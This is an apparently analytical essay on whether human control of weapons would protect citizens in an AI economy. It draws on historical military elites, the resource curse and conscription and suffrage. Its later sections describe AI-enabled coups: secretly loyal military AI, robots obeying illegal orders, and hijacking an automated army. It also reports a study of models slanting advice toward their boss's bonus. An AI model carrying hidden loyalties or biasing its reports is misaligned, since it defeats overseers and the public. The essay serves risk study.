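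Many janissaries also had jobs. *Halcyon Days XII* (2025), a collection of research on the corps, includes work on its endowments, its trade in coffee and slaves, and its links with Istanbul's craftsmen. A janissary who sold coffee was economically productive, and belonging to the corps helped protect his business. The janissaries are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that armed men can live on force alone. Their ties to shopkeepers and craftsmen also won popular support for some of their revolts. The janissaries cost the sultan money, but Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that they also limited his authority.

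Sultans who tried to replace the janissaries risked being deposed. The janissaries deposed Osman II in 1622, amid rumours that he was planning a new army, and his enemies then killed him. Selim III built a new army, trained on European lines. When the janissaries revolted, he tried to save himself in 1807 by disbanding the new troops, which left him with nobody to fight for him. TheCollector's *How the Janissaries Became the Most Powerful Force in Ottoman History* recounts that the janissaries revolted and dethroned him.

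Mahmud II came to the throne the following year. According to Sunar's *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, the janissaries threatened his life and then harassed and humiliated him for years. He spent much of that time winning over the artillery, the senior clergy and some of the corps' own officers. When the janissaries rebelled against a new system of drill in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks, and the fighting in the capital was over within a day. Thousands died in the fighting or in the executions that followed. The empire had hardly any trained army for a while, and it lost a war with Russia three years later. Sunar finds that Mahmud still feared a janissary uprising after crushing the rebellion.

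The janissaries had been doing badly against foreign armies for decades by then. They kept their position anyway, for as long as nobody in Istanbul could beat them.

### Samurai without wars

The samurai had even less fighting to do, because Japan was almost entirely at peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Most samurai had moved from the land to castle towns, where their lords paid them stipends, usually reckoned in rice that peasants had grown. With their families they made up about 5 or 6 per cent of the population. They staffed the government, but there were more samurai than jobs, and a man received his stipend because of his birth.

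Samurai armies took up firearms eagerly in the sixteenth century, although Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has suggested that samurai disliked guns because guns made them less important. Guns did them little lasting harm, because the samurai went on to control who else could have weapons. An army that did not need samurai was a much greater danger to them.

Other samurai created that army. The men who overthrew the shogun in 1868 were mostly lower- and middle-ranking samurai who feared that Japan would fall under Western control. Their government introduced conscription in 1873, which let it draw soldiers from farming families. It was also spending about a third of its revenue on samurai stipends. In 1876 it forced samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds, which paid many of them much less, and banned most samurai from wearing swords.

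Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution, led the largest revolt against these changes, from the southern domain of Satsuma. In early 1877 his men besieged the castle at Kumamoto, where a garrison of fewer than 5,000, mostly conscripts, held out for about seven weeks. The government brought in far more troops than he had, and Saigō died in the final battle that September.

The rebels had rifles and cannon, as did the government's peasant soldiers. Most of the government's officers were samurai by birth, and it sent police units of former samurai into some of the hardest fighting. The samurai class lost its privileges mainly because some of its own members found a cheaper and larger source of soldiers. Those members benefited from the change, and former samurai dominated Japanese governments for decades.

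### India under a small garrison

The British in India depended on hired soldiers from the start. In 1765 the East India Company, a trading company with its own army, took over tax collection in Bengal, and it then used land taxes to help pay for further conquests. By 1857 it employed more than five Indian soldiers for every British one. That year most of its Bengal army mutinied. The British regained control because reinforcements came from Britain, the armies of Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and Sikhs, Gurkhas and others fought on the British side.

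The British government then took over from the Company and rebuilt the army to make a mutiny less likely to succeed. It raised the ratio of British to Indian troops to roughly one to two, recruited from groups it considered loyal, and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. Around 1900 it had about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers in a country of nearly 300 million people, or one British soldier for every 4,000 inhabitants. Almost all the police were Indian.

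British rule in India lasted until August 1947, ninety years after the 1857 mutiny. The Indian army grew to more than two million during the Second World War, and in February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy rebelled. Historians disagree about how much the revolt mattered, because Britain was nearly bankrupt and already negotiating its departure, and Indian nationalists had been making the country harder to govern for a generation. But British commanders could no longer be confident that Indian troops would put down a large uprising, and Britain lacked the soldiers and money to do it without them.

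### The English crown and the landowners

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws less encouraging comparisons in his interview with 80,000 Hours. English kings, in his telling, had absolute power and owned everything but became figureheads. He also says that aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He offers the last point as his understanding, not as settled history, and historians would revise much of the account.

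No English king held absolute power for long. Medieval kings relied on landed nobles to fight for them, and barons used this to restrain kings who abused their power, according to a passage by Blaydes and Chaney that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog. Kings also needed Parliament's consent for most taxes. Charles I tried to rule without Parliament, lost a civil war to Parliament's army and was executed in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688, when William of Orange landed with a Dutch army and some of James's own officers changed sides. Parliament then banned the crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and renewed the army's legal basis only for short periods, usually a year.

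The crown had lost much of its power well before industrialisation, through military defeat and its need for taxes. The monarch is still head of the British armed forces, and soldiers still swear allegiance to him, but effective control has passed to ministers who answer to Parliament. Duvenaud's comparison works very well on this point.

Duvenaud's account fits the British aristocracy less well. Many landowners made money from industry, because they owned coal mines, docks or the land under growing towns. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the start of their serious decline to around then. Cheap grain from overseas cut farm rents, a wider electorate chose governments that taxed inherited estates,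 and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block legislation. The aristocrats eventually lost out, but about a century later than Duvenaud suggests, and votes and taxes were a large part of the reason.

Landed families also supplied a large share of the army's officers for most of this period. Until 1871 an officer in the infantry or cavalry normally bought his rank, which kept out most people without money. Yet the aristocracy never used the army to save its position. Perhaps the soldiers wouldn't have obeyed, or perhaps aristocrats who could sell land and join company boards saw no reason to risk a civil war. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't keep a similarly comfortable income from an AI economy. But the politicians who taxed the dukes were their fellow countrymen, and he worries that whoever runs an AI economy may not share humans' culture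 or think humans deserve to do well.

### Do oil states concede less?

Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to concede less to citizens they don't need, and oil states are a modern test of this. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway. In Saudi Arabia, he says, members of a large privileged class hold undemanding paid posts but risk losing them if they make trouble. Norway already had a strong democratic government, which could commit to sharing the wealth.

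Political scientists have debated this for a quarter of a century as the "resource curse", a term that also covers claims about slow growth and civil war. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy, even after accounting for income and several other differences. He proposed three explanations. Oil governments tax people lightly and spend heavily on patronage, which weakens demands for representation. They can also afford more internal security. And oil can make a country rich without the schooling and changes in work that usually come with growth.

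Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

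Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until oil-producing governments nationalised their industries in the 1970s. An average over the whole period would therefore hide any effect that began later. When they allowed for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. Their explanation makes sense, because oil can't free a government from depending on taxpayers until the government receives the money. Still, the result deserves some caution because it depends on where one divides the period.

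The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. This is mildly reassuring for countries that will be democracies when AI profits arrive. But Norway's government still depended on its citizens, who kept working and paying taxes.

Rulers with oil wealth have still needed to placate people. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing and jobs, but he didn't grant an elected national legislature. He had reason to spend the money because he still depended on his soldiers and police. If oil states concede less political power than other states while they still need loyal soldiers, a government that needed few soldiers would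 probably concede even less.

### Would the owners of automated weapons be fighters or figureheads?

The mamluks, janissaries and samurai kept their positions, whether or not they were still much use in war, until someone had a force that could defeat them. That force belonged to the government they nominally served, which acted against the mamluks in 1811, the janissaries in 1826 and the samurai in the 1870s. The cost of the samurai's stipends also gave Japan's leaders a reason to act. But being unproductive wasn't enough on its own to remove any of these groups from power, which partly supports the objection.

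These men, however, did their own fighting, or at least could, so anyone who wanted to remove them had to beat them. A person who merely owns or commands automated weapons has no such protection if the machines stop obeying him or start obeying somebody else. His position is much like that of al-Salih Ayyub, who bought the best soldiers in Egypt, and whose family then lost the country to them.

That comparison may be too harsh, because mamluks had ambitions of their own and an AI weapon might have none. If it reliably did what its commander intended, and only he could direct it, he would be safer than any mamluk sultan because he would have no comrades to pay or fear. But the English crown lost effective control even though its soldiers still swore loyalty to it. Ministers came to decide how to spend the money and whom to appoint, and they supplied most of what the monarch knew about government.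 A commander who relies on AI systems to identify threats, choose targets and report the results could similarly lose control while still signing every order.

British India is perhaps the nearest parallel to a small number of humans governing far more numerous and productive AI systems. The British, too, had to use forces drawn largely from the population they ruled. They coped by keeping the most powerful weapons for themselves and recruiting from groups unlikely to unite against them. Humans might try the same with AI systems. This worked for a long time in India, though it nearly failed in 1857, and it required tens of thousands of British soldiers who could fight if the Indian soldiers refused.

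In each of these cases, only a small minority benefited. Humans controlled the armed forces, but the Egyptian and Japanese villagers who fed the soldiers had very little say in how their countries were run. These precedents suggest that if a few people command automated forces, those few could do well for a long time, but not that everyone else would. The position of Japan's villagers changed in one way after 1873, when the government began to need their sons as soldiers. In some countries, that kind of need may have helped ordinary people win the vote.

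## Did mass armies win ordinary people political rights?

Many scholars think that states' need for soldiers helped ordinary people win political rights in much of the world, though Japan's farmers waited a long time for those rights after the government began conscripting their sons in 1873. Only about 1 per cent of Japan's population could vote in the first national election, in 1890. Parliament extended the vote to all men over 25 in 1925, after conscripts had beaten both China and Russia. If these scholars are right, governments that can fight with machines will have less reason to respect ordinary people's rights, and human control of force will protect citizens less than the "guns" objection implies.

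### Why an army might bring the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) open *War and Endogenous Democracy* with Max Weber's claim that the basis of democratisation is "everywhere purely military in character". Weber reasoned that communities needed ordinary men to fight and so had to arm them, which gave those men political power.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski made this idea measurable with the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. He expected a high ratio to make a society more equal, because rulers who need willing fighters have to offer them something. Where a few specialists do the fighting, they or their paymasters can take much of what everyone else produces, as the mamluks did. Andreski thought the masses' passive resistance was most dangerous to rulers when the state was fighting for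 survival, which implies that rulers would make concessions mainly in wartime. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he expected better transport and the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed people to make it fairly easy to hold down the whole world.

Charles Tilly put more weight on bargaining in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers who wanted to fight wars had to get men, food and money from reluctant subjects. They often sent troops against those who resisted, but they also made deals, agreeing to consult an assembly or respect local privileges so that people would resist the next demand less. Over centuries these deals produced something like citizenship, though nobody had planned it. Tilly also noted that many newer states got weapons and money from foreign patrons during the Cold War, so their rulers could build strong armies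 without making the same deals at home.

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a magazine essay of October 1945, George Orwell proposed a rough rule that ordinary people have a chance when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, and that expensive weapons favour despotism. He argued that muskets and rifles had made the American and French revolutions possible, whereas only a rich state could build tanks, battleships and bombers. He expected the atomic bomb, which perhaps three or four countries could afford to make, to take away what power to revolt subject peoples still had.

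Orwell thought cheap weapons gave ordinary people power because they could shoot back at the government, whereas Andreski thought mass armies gave them power because they could refuse to fight for it. The two theories make opposite predictions for the 1940s, because the armies of the Second World War were enormous but used very expensive weapons. Orwell's theory has fit events poorly since then. The number of democracies grew severalfold in the half-century after he wrote, even as the leading weapons became more expensive, and cheap assault rifles spread through many countries that never became democratic.

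A ruling elite could pay its soldiers well during a war and stop paying afterwards, without giving anyone a vote. Ticchi and Vindigni built a formal model to explain why it might not do this. Conscripts in the model fight hard only if they expect a share of the country's income, and if the elite breaks its promise of that share after one war, they won't fight the next.

Here is a simplified version of the argument with invented numbers. Let *L* be what the elite would lose in a defeat, *R* what it would save by cancelling its payments to citizens, and *q* the chance that another war comes soon enough to matter. The elite keeps paying only while *qL* > *R*. Suppose *q* is 50 per cent just after a war and 5 per cent after a long peace, *R* is 2, and giving citizens the vote would cost the elite 4.

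- If *L* is 1, a defeat costs so little that the elite offers nothing.
- If *L* is 20, everyone can see that the payments would stop in a long peace, because 5 per cent of 20 is only 1. But just after a war, the elite faces an expected loss of 10 if its soldiers won't fight again. It would rather concede the vote, which is hard to take back.
- If *L* is 100, the elite would go on paying even in a long peace. People therefore believe the promise, and the elite keeps its power.

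The model predicts democracy when the foreign threat is moderate and a welfare state without democracy when it is severe. Ticchi and Vindigni think this explains Germany, which had dangerous neighbours on several sides. Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, while a voting system that favoured the rich kept real power with the Prussian elite. Their evidence consists of historical cases, with no statistical test, and without a separate measure of *L* one can fit the model to almost any outcome afterwards. The model also implies that if automated weapons work equally well whatever citizens think, the elite that controls them has no military reason to offer citizens money or votes.

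### Railways and the size of armies

Technology had already both raised and lowered the number of soldiers states needed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared 443 country-years of war among thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average share of the population under arms in wartime was a little under 2 per cent in each of the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth. Before railways, an army that stayed in one place soon ate all the food nearby, so governments couldn't have fed millions of soldiers in the field even if they had managed to recruit them.

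Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution and its idea of the "nation in arms". Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789, but they did find one after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Great powers at war after 1859 had about two million more soldiers on average, and about two percentage points more of their population under arms. That share fell by a similar amount after 1970, around the time that accurate cruise missiles let states hit distant targets without sending an army.

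The evidence for the fall of mass armies is thinner than the evidence for their rise. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the countries that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear weapons and other long-range arms. The railway result also depends a good deal on the two world wars. Still, it seems clear that the era of mass armies lasted roughly a century, and that machines were replacing soldiers long before anyone worried about AI.

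They also found that democracies at war put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms than other great powers did, after adjusting for wealth, population and several other differences. This complicates Andreski's theory, since some of the link between large armies and political rights may exist because people with votes are more willing to serve.

### Did the vote follow conscription?

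*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory most directly. It covered countries from the early nineteenth century onwards, excluding years when all men could already vote. In the remaining 1,371 country-years, governments extended the vote to more classes of men 47 times. A country without conscription had about a 1.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, whether or not it was at war. A country with conscription had a 2.3 per cent chance in peacetime, which was not statistically different from the chance without conscription, and an 11.9 per cent chance in wartime. If those yearly chances held, a country with conscription would have had about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with about 9 per cent over four years of peace.

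As a check, Ingesson and colleagues looked at reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states hardly ever conscripted, and found that conscription didn't make these reforms more likely. This supports the idea that states gave men the vote in return for fighting. But conscription had no detectable effect on whether a dictatorship became a democracy, even just after a war. It also didn't protect democracies from coups. Conscripts in Algeria helped to defeat a generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle in 1961 by refusing to obey their officers, but conscripts also took part in the 1973 coup in Chile, and conscript armies overthrew elected governments in Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Turkey. So conscripts seem to have gained only the vote, which is worth much less where elections don't decide who governs.

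Other researchers attribute wider voting rights mainly to fear of revolt. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used data from the whole world since representative institutions began. He concluded that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats, and women the vote for electoral reasons. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which would have frightened a government. They didn't use unrest at home because the same crisis might have caused both the unrest and the reform. Reform was more likely after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

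The First World War makes these explanations hard to separate. In April 1917, weeks after the Russian tsar fell, the German emperor promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war, in recognition of what the people had done for the country. The Prussian parliament resisted equal voting, and Prussians got it only after a revolution in November 1918. Ingesson and colleagues adjusted for wealth, economic growth, urbanisation, land ownership and revenue from oil and minerals, but not for nearby revolutions. Their wartime figure may therefore include some of the effect that Aidt and Jensen describe.

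Finland supports the view that revolt did more than military recruitment to win ordinary people political rights. Russia ruled Finland and had disbanded its separate army by 1905. That autumn, as revolution spread through the empire, Finns staged a general strike, and in 1906 the tsar approved equal voting rights for women as well as men. In Ticchi and Vindigni's own figures for 1910, 45 per cent of Finns were on the electoral roll, compared with 22 per cent of people in heavily militarised Germany.

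Women's suffrage is the largest problem for a purely military account, since it concerns half the adult population. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) finds that women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, in 44 per cent of the countries that enfranchised them. Politicians in those countries supported reform when they faced competition and thought women would vote for them. Ticchi and Vindigni reply that women earned the vote by doing the work of absent men during the world wars. War work may have helped women win the vote in Britain, but the 1918 law enfranchised only women over 30 who met a property test, which excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

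### Conscription and taxes on the rich

The need for soldiers may have changed who paid taxes more than it changed who could vote. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage examined inheritance taxes in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000. They found little evidence that extending the vote raised the top rates, but very strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war did. They explain the higher taxes on the rich as compensation for conscription, which forced poor men to risk their lives while the rich often profited from the war. Campaigners during the First World War called for the "conscription of wealth". The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

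A simpler explanation, that wars are expensive and the rich have money, probably accounts for some of the rise in taxes on the rich. But governments had paid for earlier large wars in other ways. Britain paid for its wars against Napoleon with heavy borrowing, taxes on everyday goods, and an income tax that never went above 10 per cent.

Before 1914, several countries had wide male suffrage and police who could enforce a tax, yet they taxed the rich lightly. This matters for Davidson's argument that humans could simply tax AI income. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, voters needed a strong claim on the rich as well as the legal power to tax them, and military service gave them that claim for much of the twentieth century. People living on payments from an automated economy would need a different claim.

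### Soldiers who gained little

Many autocrats have had large conscript armies. Russia made conscription universal in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. The Soviet Union put tens of millions of people in uniform during the Second World War, but its elections after the war still had only one candidate. Eritrea has kept many of its citizens in open-ended national service since the late 1990s and has never held a national election. Andreski could answer that these governments were unusually good at suppression, which his theory allows for. But if service brings rights unless the state can suppress the people who serve, the theory offers citizens little reassurance about a state with automated police.

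Even in democracies, some soldiers gained much less from their service than others. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those from the South couldn't vote until the 1960s. Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life. Black veterans had earned a strong moral claim, and many became leaders of the civil rights movement, but the southern states didn't need their consent to stay in power. Enforcing the claim took two more decades of protest, lawsuits and federal legislation.

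The timing is also a problem. By about 1500, infantry with pikes and guns could beat mounted knights, and a commenter under the 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* asks where the democracy was. Onorato and colleagues' results suggest an answer. Guns made common soldiers useful, but until states could feed huge armies, they needed only a small part of the population and could fill the ranks with desperate men and foreigners. Most great powers other than Prussia didn't permanently stop richer men from buying or talking their way out of service until the late nineteenth century or later. This supports Andreski much more than Orwell, because cheap guns had existed for centuries before states needed nearly everyone to carry one. It still doesn't explain why Britain gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884 while relying on a small volunteer army.

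### After conscription ended

Several countries have remained democratic after ending conscription, which suggests that democracy does not depend on the need for conscripts. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. All four still hold competitive elections. India has been a democracy for most of its independent history with an all-volunteer army, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has held regular elections since. Conscription also did not keep Russia democratic, since Russia retained it while its elections stopped being competitive.

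During the Vietnam War, American campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended two years later, but no serious movement emerged to take the vote away from 18-year-olds. This suggests that people can keep a right long after the reason for granting it has gone. New voters join parties and politicians come to depend on them, so few politicians want to fight to take their votes away.

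Economic concessions have lasted less well. The top US income tax rate was 70 per cent when the draft ended, fell to 28 per cent by 1988 and is now 37 per cent. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that the case for taxing the rich as compensation faded along with mass warfare. Weaker unions and easier movement of capital across borders are also plausible causes, so the timing alone proves little. But it fits a pattern in which people keep the vote but gradually gain less from it.

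The end of conscription is also a weaker test than it seems. Volunteer armies still depend on citizens, who can decline to enlist or refuse orders, and the United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. More importantly, these governments still needed nearly everyone else as workers and taxpayers. A government that needs its citizens' income tax has a good reason to keep elections, even if it could fight a war without those citizens.

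### Could evidence separate military need from economic need?

To separate the effect of needing soldiers from the effect of needing workers, researchers would need cases in which a state depended on its people for one but not the other. A sudden threat from a neighbour can raise the need for soldiers without making workers more valuable, so researchers could compare countries that faced such threats and see whether rights expanded more where armies grew more. Railways are less useful for this purpose because they supplied mass armies but also built industrial economies, and made railwaymen and miners powerful enough to stop a country by striking. The share of people serving would be a better measure than whether a country had conscription, because a state can conscript very few people or recruit many volunteers.

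If military need is enough to win rights, an oil-rich government that sends conscripts to war should make political concessions even though it doesn't depend on their taxes. By the end of its war with Iran in 1988, Iraq had around a million men under arms out of a population of about 17 million. Oil and foreign loans paid for much of the war, and Saddam Hussein conceded no free elections. Costa Rica is close to the reverse case. It has no army, but its government relies on its people's work and taxes, and its citizens have kept their rights. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and Saddam's police would have made concessions unlikely anyway. But together with the survival of democracy after conscription ended, they suggest that economic need has protected citizens more reliably than military need.

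Costa Rica could give up its army because its people were still useful in other ways. Every democracy so far has needed its citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. People who make the "guns" objection grant that human labour will be worth almost nothing, so Costa Rica's example offers them little reassurance.

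## How would automated force free rulers from needing willing people?

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would still need some of them to serve as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains governments. First, a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, members of these forces can refuse particular orders, either individually or as whole organisations.

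Automation weakens the first check because it leaves a government with fewer armed people to keep content. Drones can't resent unpaid wages or have relatives in the crowd. Bahrain's monarchy got part of this advantage by hiring police from abroad, but they still wanted their pay and could go home. Automation weakens the second check because machines replace people who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if someone successfully controls them, don't build their own power bases, take bribes or defy their superiors out of conviction.

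Soldiers who keep their jobs would lose influence too. Cuba's Congress impeached a president in 1936 because it had no force to use against the army. A government with a few thousand armed drones could better resist threats from its army, even if the drones could do only part of the army's work.

The people who direct the machines would gain much of the power over the ruler that soldiers lost. An officer who controls ten thousand drones is more dangerous to offend than one who leads a thousand men, so a ruler would still have to keep some people happy. But there would be far fewer of them than there were soldiers, and they might have little in common with everyone else.

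### Who would the machines obey?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a very small group might come to direct an automated force. They consider AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, both far beyond anything available when they wrote. They identify three risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

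Heads of state and senior officers are best placed to make AI systems openly loyal to them, because they already have the right to give orders. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to direct them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots will therefore sometimes obey him even when his order is illegal and helps him seize power.

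A president may not have to push very hard to get military machines that follow illegal orders. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson points out that drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it. Their human operators are responsible for that. A president could remove the legal check by keeping the rule that machines do as they're told and removing the operators.

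Davidson and colleagues expect scrutiny of military AI systems and pressure to make them follow the law, so they don't expect the systems to be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders have both the motive and the authority to resist this pressure, and that a war scare could cut the scrutiny short. It's also hard to specify what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

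A little evidence suggests that AI systems can slant their advice depending on whom they report to, even when nobody asks them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. Cutting it would raise short-term profit and could secure the chief executive's bonus. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was in doubt than when it was safe. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points.

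That difference is small and marginally significant, and only five of the eight models clearly responded to the bonus when reporting to the chief executive. Giving advice about a budget is also very different from firing on a crowd. But the researchers had told every model to be objective, so a written instruction to be impartial may not fully offset a boss's influence.

Hidden loyalties would be most useful to someone with no right to command the armed forces, especially the head of an AI company. A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army that bought it while secretly advancing that person's interests. Officials, senior employees and foreign states might also try to create one. A president has less need for one because he can openly demand obedience.

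In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier if AI takes over AI research and fewer people see how companies build their systems. Detection methods may improve too, but auditors could have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its systems. This is a serious problem for the claim that governments will keep control over AI companies, because a government could own every weapon and hold every formal command while its army secretly obeyed the company that supplied its AI.

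Company executives or senior officials with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's might use it to outmanoeuvre courts and legislatures, break into military systems or build their own weapons. This wouldn't require an army to have bought any robots. Automated research and factories might let them raise a private army quickly and in secret.

This is the most speculative of the three risks. Davidson said on AXRP that he was unsure whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a president to seize power. He thinks the most obvious use would be getting advice on how to put loyal machines into the army. The danger also depends on a few projects staying well ahead of the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to keep them ahead, though they acknowledge some evidence against this. In one dataset, the most expensive models came from four groups in the years up to 2020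 and from more than twenty afterwards.

### Administrators instead of commanders

Plotters today have to get soldiers to go along with them, which is the hardest part of a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as an attempt to convince each unit that the others have already accepted it. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope that nobody contradicts them. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and rely on nobody daring to be the first to object.

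In his interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud says a few people might have "sysadmin access to the robot army", meaning administrator control over what the machines do. They wouldn't need to persuade any commanders. Today, if a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can check by calling soldiers they know. With a robot army, outsiders and even the government could hardly tell who was in charge until somebody used the machines.

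The argument is strongest if one set of credentials controls most of the force. A plotter who controlled the drones but not the tanks would still have to bargain with whoever controlled the tanks. But even separately controlled systems might share a weakness that exposes much of the force. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI from a single project could design most of an army's machines, and that designers in a hurry would reuse the same software.

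Someone the government did not choose may also end up with access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack could give the attacker control of an automated army, not just disable it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because machines can't feel the loyalty and honour these states rely on. Even if dictators become less secure, citizens may not benefit, because an army can pass from one small group to another without ordinary people gaining any influence over it.

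### Ten units and one order

A simple example shows how early the human veto begins to fail. Suppose a president orders ten units to clear protesters from the capital, and he needs at least seven to obey. Each human unit obeys with probability 0.6, whatever the others do, and machine units always obey. If *m* of the ten are machines, he needs 7 − *m* of the 10 − *m* human units. For *m* up to 7, his chance of success is

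Σ C(10 − *m*, *j*) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where *j* is the number of human units that obey and runs from 7 − *m* to 10 − *m*. C(10 − *m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose those *j* units.

| Machine units | Human units he needs | Chance that the order succeeds | Chance that it fails if a given human unit refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 38% | 77% |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 71% | 46% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 91% | 18% |
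| 7 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 0% |

Replacing three units with machines nearly doubles the president's chance of success. With five machine units he succeeds about nine times in ten, even though half the force is still human and the soldiers are no more willing to obey. Soldiers therefore lose most of their power to stop him by refusing well before machines can do the job alone.

The figures for success probably understate the problem, because soldiers would notice the machines too. Suppose a soldier would lose as much from a failed refusal as he would gain from a successful one. He is then better off refusing only if the order is more likely than not to fail. In an all-human force, the order has a 77 per cent chance of failing if his unit refuses, so he is better off refusing. With three machine units, that chance falls to 46 per cent, and he is better off obeying. As more soldiers decide to obey,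 the probability that each human unit obeys rises above 0.6, and the president's chance of success rises above 71 per cent.

A coup can also need far less than 70 per cent of an army. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten who carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. In such cases, most of the army stays out of the way. Davidson suggests on AXRP that control of 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction is therefore a risky default for military machines, because although it protects a crowd when a ruler needs most of the army to act, it helps a plotter who needs only a small part of it.

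### What if the units don't decide separately?

Human units watch one another, so refusals can spread. In the extreme case, all the human units do the same thing, obeying together with probability 0.6 and refusing together with probability 0.4. The order then succeeds 60 per cent of the time with zero to six machine units, and always succeeds with seven. If soldiers act together, their veto survives partial automation much better than it does in the table. With five machine units, they block the order 40 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent.

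Most armies probably fall between these cases. The machines also make a mutiny harder to start, because human units can see them advancing and may conclude that the order is being carried out. With fewer human commanders in the force, a battalion commander who would have joined a mutiny after two others did has fewer examples to follow.

Machines that run the same model may behave even more alike than soldiers do, because they share the same training. If one refuses an order, the others may well refuse it too. In the example, four machine units could block the order together, because only six units would be left and the president needs seven. Seven machine units could decide the outcome by themselves. If their shared model had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the president would succeed 90 per cent of the time, whatever the three human units did.

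Whether machines would refuse orders depends on how developers train them. Armies expect human subordinates to question some illegal orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that developers can also design AI systems to refuse certain commands, even though most people agree that such systems aren't moral agents.

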